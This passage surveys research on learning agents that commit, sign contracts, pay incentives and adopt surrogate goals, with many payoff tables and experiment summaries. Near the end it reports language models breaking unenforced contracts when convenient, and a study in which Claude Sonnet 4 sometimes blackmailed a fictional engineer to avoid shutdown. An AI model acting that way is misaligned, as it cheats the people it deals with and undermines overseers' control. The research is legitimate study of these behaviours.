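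Owners also have to keep their reports and payment policies fixed while the agents learn. Once Row's agent has settled on Down, Column's owner could earn 6 instead of 5 for a while by switching its report to its true payoffs. The model rules this out by letting owners report only once.

The equilibrium results also require owners to know a lot about one another. To find the best report in the example with equal costs, Firm 1's owner needs to know what Firm 2's owner has reported and that Firm 2's agent will respond. If Firm 2 always produced 1/6, reporting 3/8 would permanently lower Firm 1's profit to about 0.0239. Kolumbus and colleagues likewise assume that owners choosing payment policies have full information. They suggest that owners might find good policies through a further layer of learning, but they do not model this.

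## Learning to use binding plans and contracts

When regret-minimising agents pay one another, their owners choose the payments and the agents only learn how to play. An agent can also learn when to enter a binding agreement, if something else enforces it. In a simulation, the program that runs the game can easily enforce an agreement by carrying out a promised action or moving reward from one agent to another.

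A binding action removes a choice without changing any payoffs, whereas a binding transfer of reward modifies the payoffs of the agent's choices but leaves it free to choose.

### Learning whether to commit to an action

In *Learning to Commit in Repeated Games*, Airiau and Sen (2006) let two learning agents commit to an action before each round. An agent that commits announces its action and must play it, and the other agent then replies. If both want to commit, a coin toss decides which one does. If neither wants to, they move at the same time.

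An ordinary learning method can learn the value of committing under these rules because the other agent replies after the announcement, so the method can learn the reply as a consequence of announcing. In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, the driver decides before the hitchhiker chooses whether to pay.

In the running example, Column gets 1 if nobody commits and 5 if it alone commits to Left. But when Column tries to commit to Left, Row does better by trying to commit to Up, because Row then gets 6 instead of 5 whenever it wins the toss. If both try to commit, Row averages 5.5 and Column averages 3.

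Airiau and Sen tested the rules on all 57 two-player, two-action games in which the players rank the four outcomes and no outcome is best for both. In five games, both agents did better when they could commit. In one of these, an agent's dominant action leads to payoffs of 2 and 3, while committing to its other action leads to 3 and 4. In nine more games, the outcome changed but did not benefit both agents. Commitment also helped the agents on larger games with random payoffs. Without it, about three times as many of the outcomes that repeated play could sustain would have been better for both agents than the one they reached.

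The option to commit did not produce mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Airiau and Sen assumed that an agent always plays its best response to a commitment.

### Plans that bind only if everyone agrees

A player can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by committing to cooperate only if the other player commits too. Some versions of this idea require the players to reveal their strategies or source code to each other. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and colleagues avoid that requirement with a "Markov commitment game", in which each step has three stages:

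1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the joint plan.
3. If all accept, the environment makes them carry out the plan. If anyone rejects it, each agent chooses its action independently.

Zhu and colleagues apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
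| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Suppose Agent 2 proposes to cooperate and accepts the plan only if Agent 1 has also proposed to cooperate. Without an agreement, Agent 2 defects. If Agent 1 proposes cooperation and accepts the plan, it gets −1. If it proposes defection, Agent 2 rejects the plan and defects, so Agent 1 gets −2 at best. Agent 2 also defects if Agent 1 proposes cooperation and then rejects the plan, so Agent 1 again gets −2 at best. Agent 1 can never get the payoff of 0 for exploiting a cooperator, because Agent 2 cooperates only under a plan that binds them both.

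Agent 1 therefore does best by using the same strategy as Agent 2, which makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues call this equilibrium Pareto-dominant, meaning that no other outcome would benefit one agent without hurting the other. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because Agent 1 cannot get more than −2 if Agent 2 rejects every plan and defects.

Because every agent can refuse, this protocol helps only when a plan benefits everyone. In the running example, Row gets 6 without an agreement, more than in any other outcome. Row would therefore reject Down/Left, which gives it 5, and Column would be left with 1. Column does better if it can commit without Row's consent.

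### Learning what to propose and accept

In Zhu and colleagues' system, each agent learns one policy for making proposals, another for accepting or rejecting plans, and a third for acting when there is no agreement. Their training method, differentiable commitment learning, adjusts all three to increase the agent's own long-term reward. At each step, the agent's expected return is

a × (value of the plan) + (1 − a) × (value of acting independently)

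where a is the probability that every agent accepts. A new proposal can change the value of the plan, and it can also change a.

To see why a matters, suppose Agent 2 always proposes cooperation, Agent 1 accepts every plan, and both defect if there is no agreement. Early in training, Agent 2 might accept half of all plans, whatever they contain. Agent 1 then expects −1.5 from proposing cooperation and −1 from proposing defection, so it learns to propose defection. But Agent 2 gets −3 if it cooperates alone and −2 if there is no agreement, so it learns to reject plans that exploit it. Once Agent 2 accepts 90% of plans for mutual cooperation and 10% of plans that exploit it, Agent 1 expects −1.1 from proposing cooperation and −1.8 from proposing defection.

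An ordinary learner could discover which proposals succeed by trying many of them. In differentiable commitment learning, the agent also calculates how a small change in its proposal would alter the other agents' probabilities of accepting, and how that would alter its own return. It then includes this effect in its policy update. Accepting is a yes-or-no decision, which has no slope to calculate, so Zhu and colleagues replace the random draw that decides acceptance with a smooth approximation.

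Even so, the agents may settle on mutual defection because they seldom try the right proposals. Zhu and colleagues therefore add an optional "incentive-compatibility" term to the training of the proposal policy:

λ × sum over all agents of min(0, value of the plan − value of acting independently)

The number λ sets the strength of the term. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a plan in which only Agent 2 cooperates gives Agent 2 a value of −3, compared with −2 without an agreement, so proposing it incurs a penalty of λ. A plan for mutual cooperation incurs no penalty because both agents gain from it. The term never rewards a proposer for making the others better off than they would be without a plan.

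Zhu and colleagues describe the agents as self-interested because each can still reject any plan that does not benefit it. But with this term, an agent's training no longer depends only on its own return. The term modifies the proposal policy's payoffs so that harm to others lowers them.

In the basic version of the method, each agent has access to the others' policies during training. In a decentralised version, each agent instead estimates the others' policies and values from their behaviour and rewards, so it must still observe those rewards.

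### Experiments with binding plans

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate, for a joint payoff of −2. The decentralised version reached the same result with larger swings during training. Agents that learned independently, without any agreements, and agents that could agree on transfers of reward both soon settled on mutual defection, for a joint payoff of −4.

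Zhu and colleagues also tested a mediator, a third party trained to maximise the agents' total reward by choosing actions for any agents that let it. It came second when its training was unconstrained. With constraints meant to keep the agents willing to follow it, training settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

In the next game, the two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four squares. At each step, an agent gains 1 for every square it has advanced, and the other agent loses 2. Both get 0 if they stay where they started and −3 per step if they have swapped ends. In games of 16 steps, differentiable commitment learning trained the agents to stay put and get 0. None of the comparison methods converged to this outcome.

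In a third game, no plan for a single round can help both agents:

| | A₁ | A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **A₁** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **A₂** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A₂ is dominant, so selfish agents both play it and get nothing. But if they take turns, each gains 1 every two rounds. Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to plans that cover several rounds, and the agents learned to alternate. Over 16 rounds, alternating gives each agent 8 before discounting, while the other methods earned much less.

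Zhu and colleagues also tested larger groups in a public goods game, using the incentive-compatibility term. Agents can contribute to a shared pool, which grows by half. If they divide the pool equally, the contributor gives up 1 for each unit contributed, and the group's total payoff rises by 0.5. The highest possible totals below assume that each agent can contribute one unit.

| Agents | Share of plans accepted | Total payoff | Highest possible total | Training time |
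|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 | 12 hours |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5 | 32 hours |

The agents accepted nearly all plans in every group, but the larger groups fell short of the highest possible total. Their results fit plans in which about four of the five agents contribute, or about seven of the ten. In the group of five, each contributor gains 0.2 if four agents contribute but loses 0.1 if only three do. In the group of ten, each contributor gains 0.05 if seven agents contribute but loses 0.1 if only six do. So the agents seem to have learned plans with about as much free-riding as the contributors could accept.

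### Contracts that change the payoffs

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let agents agree on transfers of reward rather than on which actions to take. One agent proposes a "formal contract" that specifies how much reward each agent will give up or receive for every combination of state and actions. These transfers always sum to zero. The contract may also include a one-time transfer on signing. If all the agents accept, it applies for the rest of the game; otherwise, they play the original game.

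In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a contract could make any agent that defects pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Under this contract, cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does. An agent that signs can still defect, but it cannot avoid the payment. Both agents should accept the contract, since each would get −1 with it and −2 without it.

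Christoffersen and colleagues prove that such contracts lead to the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's strategy is also optimal from every state the game could reach, which rules out empty threats. The theorem assumes that all agents observe the full state of the game, only one agent may propose contracts, and contracts can depend on every state and every agent's actions. Contracts must also allow payments as large as the most reward an agent could collect over the whole game. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 100 times the largest reward for a single step.

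The proof first finds the most the proposer can get. The other agents will refuse any contract that gives them less than they would get without one, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible total minus what the others would get without a contract. It can reach this limit with a contract that heavily fines any departure from the best joint policy and charges the others a signing payment equal to their gains. The other agents are then indifferent between accepting and refusing, but they cannot all refuse in equilibrium, because the proposer could always offer them slightly more.

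The proposer therefore takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best total is −2 and the other agent gets −2, as it would without a contract, so the proposer ends up with 0. In the running example, the best total is 10. If Column proposes, Row must get 6 and Column keeps 4. If Row proposes, Column must get 1 and Row keeps 9. A binding plan without payments could not get Row to switch from Up.

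Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this division may be unfair, and that limiting the payments could make it fairer but would reduce the total. They show that letting several agents propose is not a simple solution, because an agent may then steer the game towards a state that strengthens its position when another agent proposes, and the total can fall below its maximum.

The theorem also depends on contracts that can bind every player. An example in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* shows that a player who can bind only itself may need to commit to both actions and payments. In it, the leader chooses A or B, and the follower chooses X, Y or Z. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

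| Follower's choice | Leader plays A | Leader plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Y** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Z** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

B is dominant for the leader, so the follower plays Y and the leader gets 0. If the leader can only offer payments, it has to pay the follower 2 to play X, which uses up its whole gain. If it can only commit to a mixture of A and B, the follower prefers Z to X whenever the leader might play B. But suppose the leader commits to playing A a third of the time and to paying the follower 1 if the outcome is B and X. The follower then expects 2/3 from each of its choices, so a tiny extra payment makes it choose X. The leader's expected payoff is about 1/3.

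### Learning to propose and sign contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on several games. The researchers chose the form of each contract in advance and left the agents to settle a single number, such as the size of a fine.

In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues' agents had to clear waste from a river for apples to grow. The contract pays an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes, compared with the 1 an apple is worth, and the other agents share the cost. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so picking the last few in an area leaves fewer for everyone later. The contract makes an agent pay the other agents up to 10 for taking an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby.

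Ordinary reinforcement learning had trouble with contracts in the more complex games. Early in training, the agents do not yet know how to benefit from a good contract, so the proposer may give up on it too soon. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two phases, a method they call Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). The agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts and learn how much each contract is worth to them. The researchers then freeze this behaviour and train the agents to propose and accept contracts.

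In Cleanup, groups trained with MOCA collected more reward than agents that learned separately, and at least as much as a single controller trained to maximise the group's total. Ordinary training with contracts worked for two agents but fell behind with more. MOCA gave similar results in Harvest with four and eight agents. With two agents, separate learning did best because the agents had enough room to stay out of each other's way.

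In another game, slow cars block an ambulance that loses 100 for each step of delay, while each car loses 1. The best outcome for the group requires the cars to wait, which makes them worse off, so they would reject a plan that bound them to wait without compensation. With contracts, the ambulance can transfer reward to the cars, and the agents did much better than those that learned separately.

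In a public goods game, the single controller beat MOCA, especially in larger groups, while ordinary training with contracts kept up with the controller. MOCA also led to mutual defection in Zhu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, although Christoffersen and colleagues report that contracts reached the best joint outcome in theirs. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a specific set of contracts and handcrafted rules. The success of formal contracts in these experiments may therefore depend heavily on researchers already knowing which behaviour to reward.

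### Rewards without a contract

Agents can also reward one another without promising anything. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained agents to give rewards directly to others. Each agent has an "incentive function", a neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs how much reward to give them. The recipients cannot refuse these rewards, and the giver can change them at any time.

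Within a single game, a selfish agent has no reason to pay for help it has already received. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that allowing such gifts cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. Yang and colleagues' agents have a reason to pay because the recipients are still learning, and payments can shape what they learn. A recipient updates its policy using the rewards it received. The giver then plays against the updated policy and adjusts its incentive function to increase its own return.

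In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yang and colleagues study, an agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Each agent can also reward the other for its choice. An agent becomes more likely to cooperate once the reward it receives for cooperating exceeds the reward for defecting by more than 1. The agent giving the reward gains 2 when the other cooperates, so it learns to offer enough. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation, and the agents in their experiments came close to its joint payoff of −2.

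When only one agent could give rewards, it instead defected and paid the other agent to cooperate, for a joint payoff of about −3. If the giver pays 1.1 each time, it gets −1.1 and the recipient gets −1.9. The recipient does slightly better than under mutual defection, but the giver gets nearly all of the gain.

A giver can also lower its rewards once the recipient has formed a habit. Yang and colleagues tested a game in which Agent 1 gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if Agent 2 pulls a lever, losing 1 point. Agent 2 would get 0 by doing nothing. Agent 2 learned to pull the lever when Agent 1 could reward it, and their combined return came close to the maximum of 9. Yet Agent 2's average return, including the rewards, was below 0. Yang and colleagues explain that by the time the rewards had fallen below 1, Agent 2 was exploring so little that it might not go back to doing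 nothing. Under a formal contract, Agent 2 could have refused any offer below 1, and Agent 1 could not have lowered the reward later.

The experiments also put little or no penalty on giving rewards during training. The penalty was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a ten-thousandth of its full size in Cleanup. Two agents in Cleanup learned to divide the work, with one cleaning the river while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined score came close to that of a single controller, but this does not show that the apple picker would have rewarded the cleaner under the full penalty. Yang and colleagues found that too large a penalty drove the rewards to zero before the recipients had time to respond. They leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

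### Contracts between language models

A language model can read the terms of a contract and decide whether to support it without any training in the game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with other ways of encouraging cooperation. They used five models from 2024 and 2025, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small Traveler's Dilemma, a public goods game and a game about trust.

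For contracts, each model proposed a set of payments between the players. The models then voted on the proposals and played under the winning one. They chose a mediator in the same way. A mediator is a third party that follows a publicly known plan and acts for every player that delegates its move. For example, it might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. In Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1. If the other player delegates to this mediator, a player gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

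The other arrangements relied on memory. In one, the same players met repeatedly and remembered recent rounds. In the others, partners changed and each model received its new partner's recent record, sometimes along with the records of that partner's earlier partners.

Tewolde and colleagues scored payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common over 1,000 steps.

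| Arrangement | Average, all models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 99.9% |

Both forms of enforcement greatly increased cooperation. The reported uncertainties are about 4 points for contracts and 8 for mediators, so the evidence that contracts work better than mediators is weak. Repeated play did almost as well after selection. Nothing enforced promises there, but players could respond to a defection in the next round.

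The gains varied by model. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, while GPT-4o averaged 45%. A score can exceed 100% because contracts move payoffs between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues say it was sometimes too generous.

No model learned during these games. The selection step changed only how common each model was. The results show that existing models can often recognise a useful agreement, mostly for selfish reasons according to their written reasoning. The games did not test what further training with contracts would teach a model.

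In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a longer task. Two players cross a board of coloured squares and must give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often need each other's help. A player may promise to supply the chips for some of its partner's later moves, but by the time those moves come, it may already have what it wanted and can break its promise.

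Wyse and colleagues let the models negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a program transfers the agreed chips automatically, and a player who cannot supply a promised chip gets a final score of zero. In another, the contract stays in ordinary language and a separate model judges which moves it covers. A third version transfers points at the end, which directly changes the players' payoffs. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did.

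### Signing and keeping an agreement

The trained agents in these experiments learned what to propose and when to accept, while the environment enforced their agreements. In Zhu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, for example, agents almost always proposed and accepted mutual cooperation by the end of training, but their probability of cooperating without an agreement had fallen to zero.

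Language models also have trouble keeping agreements that nobody enforces. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that they broke contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. They also negotiated poorly, getting less value from their contracts than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions. The paper concludes that AI agents will need outside institutions to make them comply, because their owners may also profit when they cheat.

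A learner can discover from its true payoffs alone that signing an agreement benefits it. If Column can bind itself to Left before Row moves, and Row cannot commit first, ordinary training favours signing. But if nothing enforces the agreement once Row has played Down, Column learns from the same training to break it.

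## Training language models to hold a surrogate goal

An agent that reliably acts on modified payoffs by itself needs nobody to enforce its commitments. Researchers have tried to make language models do this by giving them a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats towards something the agent's owner does not care about. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017, and Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested several ways of putting it into practice in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026).

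In their example, Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertising against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

Bob therefore makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on hostile advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is as likely as before to give in. But if it refuses, she burns the money and Bob loses nothing.

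A fixed-utility chooser with Bob's true payoffs would ignore a threat to burn money, because burning it does not harm Bob. Alice could foresee this and would threaten him with advertising instead. The surrogate goal can help Bob only if his agent is willing to give up the market to prevent something that does not harm him.

### Why the agent must weigh both threats equally

Suppose Bob's departure would be worth $300 to Alice and cost Bob $200, while the advertising would cost Alice $100 and Bob $500. The agent gives in to 40% of advertising threats, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails. Alice then expects to gain 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = $60 from each threat, and Bob expects to lose 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 500 = $380.

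What Alice does next depends on how often the agent gives in to threats to burn money.

| Agent gives in to burning threats | Alice's gain from a burning threat | Alice's better threat | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −$100 | Advertising | $380 |
| 30% of the time | $20 | Advertising | $380 |
| 40% of the time | $60 | Either | $380 or $80 |
| 50% of the time | $100 | Burning | $100 |

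If the agent takes burning threats less seriously than advertising threats, Alice has no reason to switch. If it takes them more seriously, she will switch, but she may also start making threats that were not worthwhile before. With these payoffs, Alice profits from a threat only if the agent gives in more than 25% of the time. An agent that gives in to 20% of advertising threats would receive none, but if it gave in to 30% of burning threats, Alice would make them, and Bob would lose $60 on average instead of nothing.

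Equal weights rule out this loss, but they leave Alice indifferent, so she might still choose advertising. As a remedy, Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original kind of threat. If the agent gave in to only 35% of advertising threats, Alice would expect $40 from advertising and $60 from burning. But if she didn't know about the surrogate goal, or ignored it, she would keep threatening Bob with advertising, and his expected loss would rise from $380 to $395.

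The two threats must also cost Alice the same amount. If the advertising brought her $20 of new business, its net cost would be $80, and the matching threat would be to burn $80.

Alice loses nothing from the arrangement, but she would lose if Bob committed his agent to refusing every threat. Bob also does not have to estimate how strong her position is, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone. However, Alice does have to believe that his agent really has the surrogate goal.

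### Safe Pareto improvements

We can write the example as a game in which Alice chooses a threat and the agent gives in or refuses. Each cell lists Alice's payoff, then Bob's true payoff.

| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens advertising** | 300, −200 | −100, −500 |
| **Alice threatens burning** | 300, −200 | −100, 0 |

The agent also values the burning at −500, so its modified payoffs are the same in both rows. If that leads it to act the same way in both, replacing the advertising threat with the burning threat makes no difference to Alice and can only help Bob. This holds however often the agent gives in.

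A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off, and at least one better off in some outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for players who send representatives to play on their behalf. By default, each player would tell its representative to play the original game as well as it can. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether the players could do better without assigning probabilities to what the representatives will do. In their model, the players may jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the available actions and to value outcomes differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer give examples where this works and prove that safe Pareto improvements are closely related to a way of matching the outcomes of one game with those of another. They also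 prove that, under specific assumptions about how representatives play, finding such an improvement is NP-complete, so computer scientists do not expect any method to solve every large case quickly.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain the value of avoiding predictions with the game of Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve:

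| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The players could toss a coin to decide who swerves. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither wants the coin toss. Even a player who doesn't expect this has a reason to claim they do.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to have the players agree on a better game rather than on an outcome. In their version, Player 2 can also concede, which gives the players 8 and 0. Player 2 would never choose this, because swerving is always better. The players now write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and bind themselves to carry out a certain plan for each combination. If Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", for example, Player 1 actually dares, Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 hands over 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. The full set of plans gives this game:

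| | "Dare" | "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **"Dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **"Swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling does not change which action a player prefers, so the new game is strategically equivalent to the old one. If the players would play both games the same way, they gain from the switch whatever they believe about each other.

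*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extends the idea to players who do have probabilistic beliefs and who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In one of its games, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their owners. Meeting in slot 1 gives the owners payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. This happens if each owner expects the other to yield and submits a program that always chooses that owner's favourite slot.

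DiGiovanni and colleagues let the owners wrap such a program in a second one that can renegotiate. The wrapped programs first compute what the original programs would have done. If that outcome is wasteful and both wrapped programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they do what the original programs would have done. Two assistants that both refuse to yield could thus end up in slot 3, while an assistant whose counterpart would have yielded still gets its favourite slot.

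Owners might fear that being willing to renegotiate weakens their position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each owner will prefer some program that renegotiates if the owner is certain that the others won't punish renegotiation and chooses to renegotiate whenever its expected payoff is the same either way. Under similar assumptions, each owner is sure of at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. That payoff is 1 in the scheduling game, and the owners may get no more than this.

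Most of these results depend on players treating games with the same structure in the same way. A language model may not do this, because it responds to the wording of a situation as well as to the payoffs. For a surrogate goal to work in a language model, someone has to make the model treat such games the same way, which Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory assumes players already do.

### The experiment

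Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 short scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user and the model must either give in or refuse. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the default version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would cost the restaurant. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

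The researchers first needed suitable behaviour to copy. In early trials, some models seemed inclined to refuse every threat, which would have made equal treatment trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote long instructions telling the models to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore any that would not harm the user. The original behaviour is thus partly a product of these instructions.

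They then sampled 20 answers to each threat and recorded how often the model gave in. Their main test compared how often the original model gave in to the default threat with how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat. They squared the difference between these two rates for each scenario and averaged the squares over all scenarios.

This measure detects errors that don't show up in an overall average. Suppose the original model gives in 20% of the time in one scenario and 80% in another. A modified model that gives in 50% of the time in both has the same overall rate, but its mean squared difference from the original is 0.09.

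Chance can also make two identical rates look different. If both true rates are 50%, the squared difference between the rates observed in two sets of 20 answers will average 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error. The corrected figure is right on average, but it can fall below zero when the true difference is small.

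### Three ways to add the goal

**Prompting.** The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals to the model and instruct it to treat the burning of $1,000 exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user. The prompt included examples of which situations count as surrogate threats. These instructions had to override earlier instructions to ignore harmless threats.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sample answers, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In one version, they collected the model's own answers to the default threats, including its written reasoning, and trained it to give those answers to the matching surrogate threats. For example, if the model gave in to 2 out of 10 rumour threats, it would be trained on two answers that gave in to the burning threat and eight that refused. They also trained it to keep its old responses to default threats and to refuse pointless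 ones.

In other versions, GPT-4 supplied the sample answers. The researchers discarded some of these so that the share giving in to the threat matched GPT-3.5's original rate. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers generally worked better than training it on GPT-4's answers to the default threats. Training it on decisions without reasoning worked poorly.

**Detection, translation and response.** The third method splits the task into three separate calls to a language model, with ordinary code passing text between them:

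1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount.
3. In a fresh context, the model responds to the rewritten scenario. If the first step found no surrogate threat, it responds to the original text.

The model's input in the last step doesn't mention surrogate goals or burning money. This matters because the model might be less likely to give in if the input showed that the threat was harmless. If the first two steps worked perfectly, the model would be certain to treat the two threats alike. The researchers also tried fine-tuning GPT-3.5 for the translation step.

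### Results

Although the paper appeared in 2026, the models date from 2023 and 2024.

| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the original response when the threat is to burn money | Much worse than the others | Best | Close second |
| Keeping the response to default threats | Poor | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Refusing pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally good | Good |
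| Average shift in situations without a threat | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | About 9% | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding | Sometimes much lower | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The row on situations without a threat comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which the model could keep money from burning. The researchers did not want an agent that wastes its owner's resources on this, for example by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Some scenarios were misleading, such as one in which a bush fire "threatens" a house with money inside. The fine-tuned models also received the simple prompt in this test, so fine-tuning may not be responsible for the whole 9%.

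The simple prompt affected some models more than others. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the general tests, mainly because it refused to answer more often. The similarly capable GPT-4 did not, but it refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it has the fewest side effects. However, the comparison with fine-tuning is weaker than it appears in the table. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to translate the threat when carrying out the three steps and produced usable translations for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Three-step results are therefore missing for nearly half the scenarios on the only model tested with both methods.

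### What the models acquired

In the three-step method, the code decides when to swap one threat for another, and the model that answers acts on the same preferences as before, so it does not acquire a new goal. The code works like Schelling's devices outside the agent. If someone removed the code, the model would go back to ignoring burning threats.

Fine-tuning changed the model itself. In two versions, including the one where GPT-3.5 learned from its own answers, the model received no explanation of surrogate goals during training or testing. Its instructions still told it to ignore threats that would not harm the user, but it learned to give in to some of them. In the running example, the bonus for Left affected Column similarly.

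This does not show that the model came to dislike burning money. Its training answers discussed the harm from rumours or bad publicity, so it may only have learned to answer text about burning money as if it were about that harm. A fixed-utility chooser with a general dislike of burning money would also try to prevent it when nobody was making a threat. The researchers treated that as an error and wanted a much narrower rule that applies only when someone threatens to burn their own money to coerce the user. Their tests therefore measure whether a model responds the same way to both kinds of threat, and a model scores better without the broader preference.

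The difference would matter more if the agent had more than two options. If threatened with hostile advertising, Bob's agent could prepare its own campaign to limit the damage, but it is unclear what the matching response to a threat to burn money would be. Advertising might also harm a third company, while burning money would not. Oesterheld and colleagues raise both problems and leave them open.

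Every threat in the experiment was also a fixed piece of text, so the experiment did not test whether a threatener who could adapt would switch to burning money or look for threats that the agent handles badly. Small errors could matter against such a threatener. In the numerical example, suppose the agent gives in to 24% of advertising threats and 27% of burning threats. Alice would lose $4 on average by threatening advertising but gain $8 by threatening to burn money. She would then make a threat where she previously would have made none, and Bob would lose $54 on average. A gap of 3 percentage points in every scenario would give a mean squared difference of only about 0.001. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

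### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

The 32 test scenarios came from the same collection as the 69 used for training. In one variant, the researchers trained the model only on scenarios where carrying out the threat would be immoral and tested it on the others, but each test was still a short written story with the same two choices. An agent that negotiates over weeks of emails would face threats much less like the ones it was trained on.

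More recent work on Anthropic's Claude models suggests that good results on familiar cases can be misleading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the sample answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1%.

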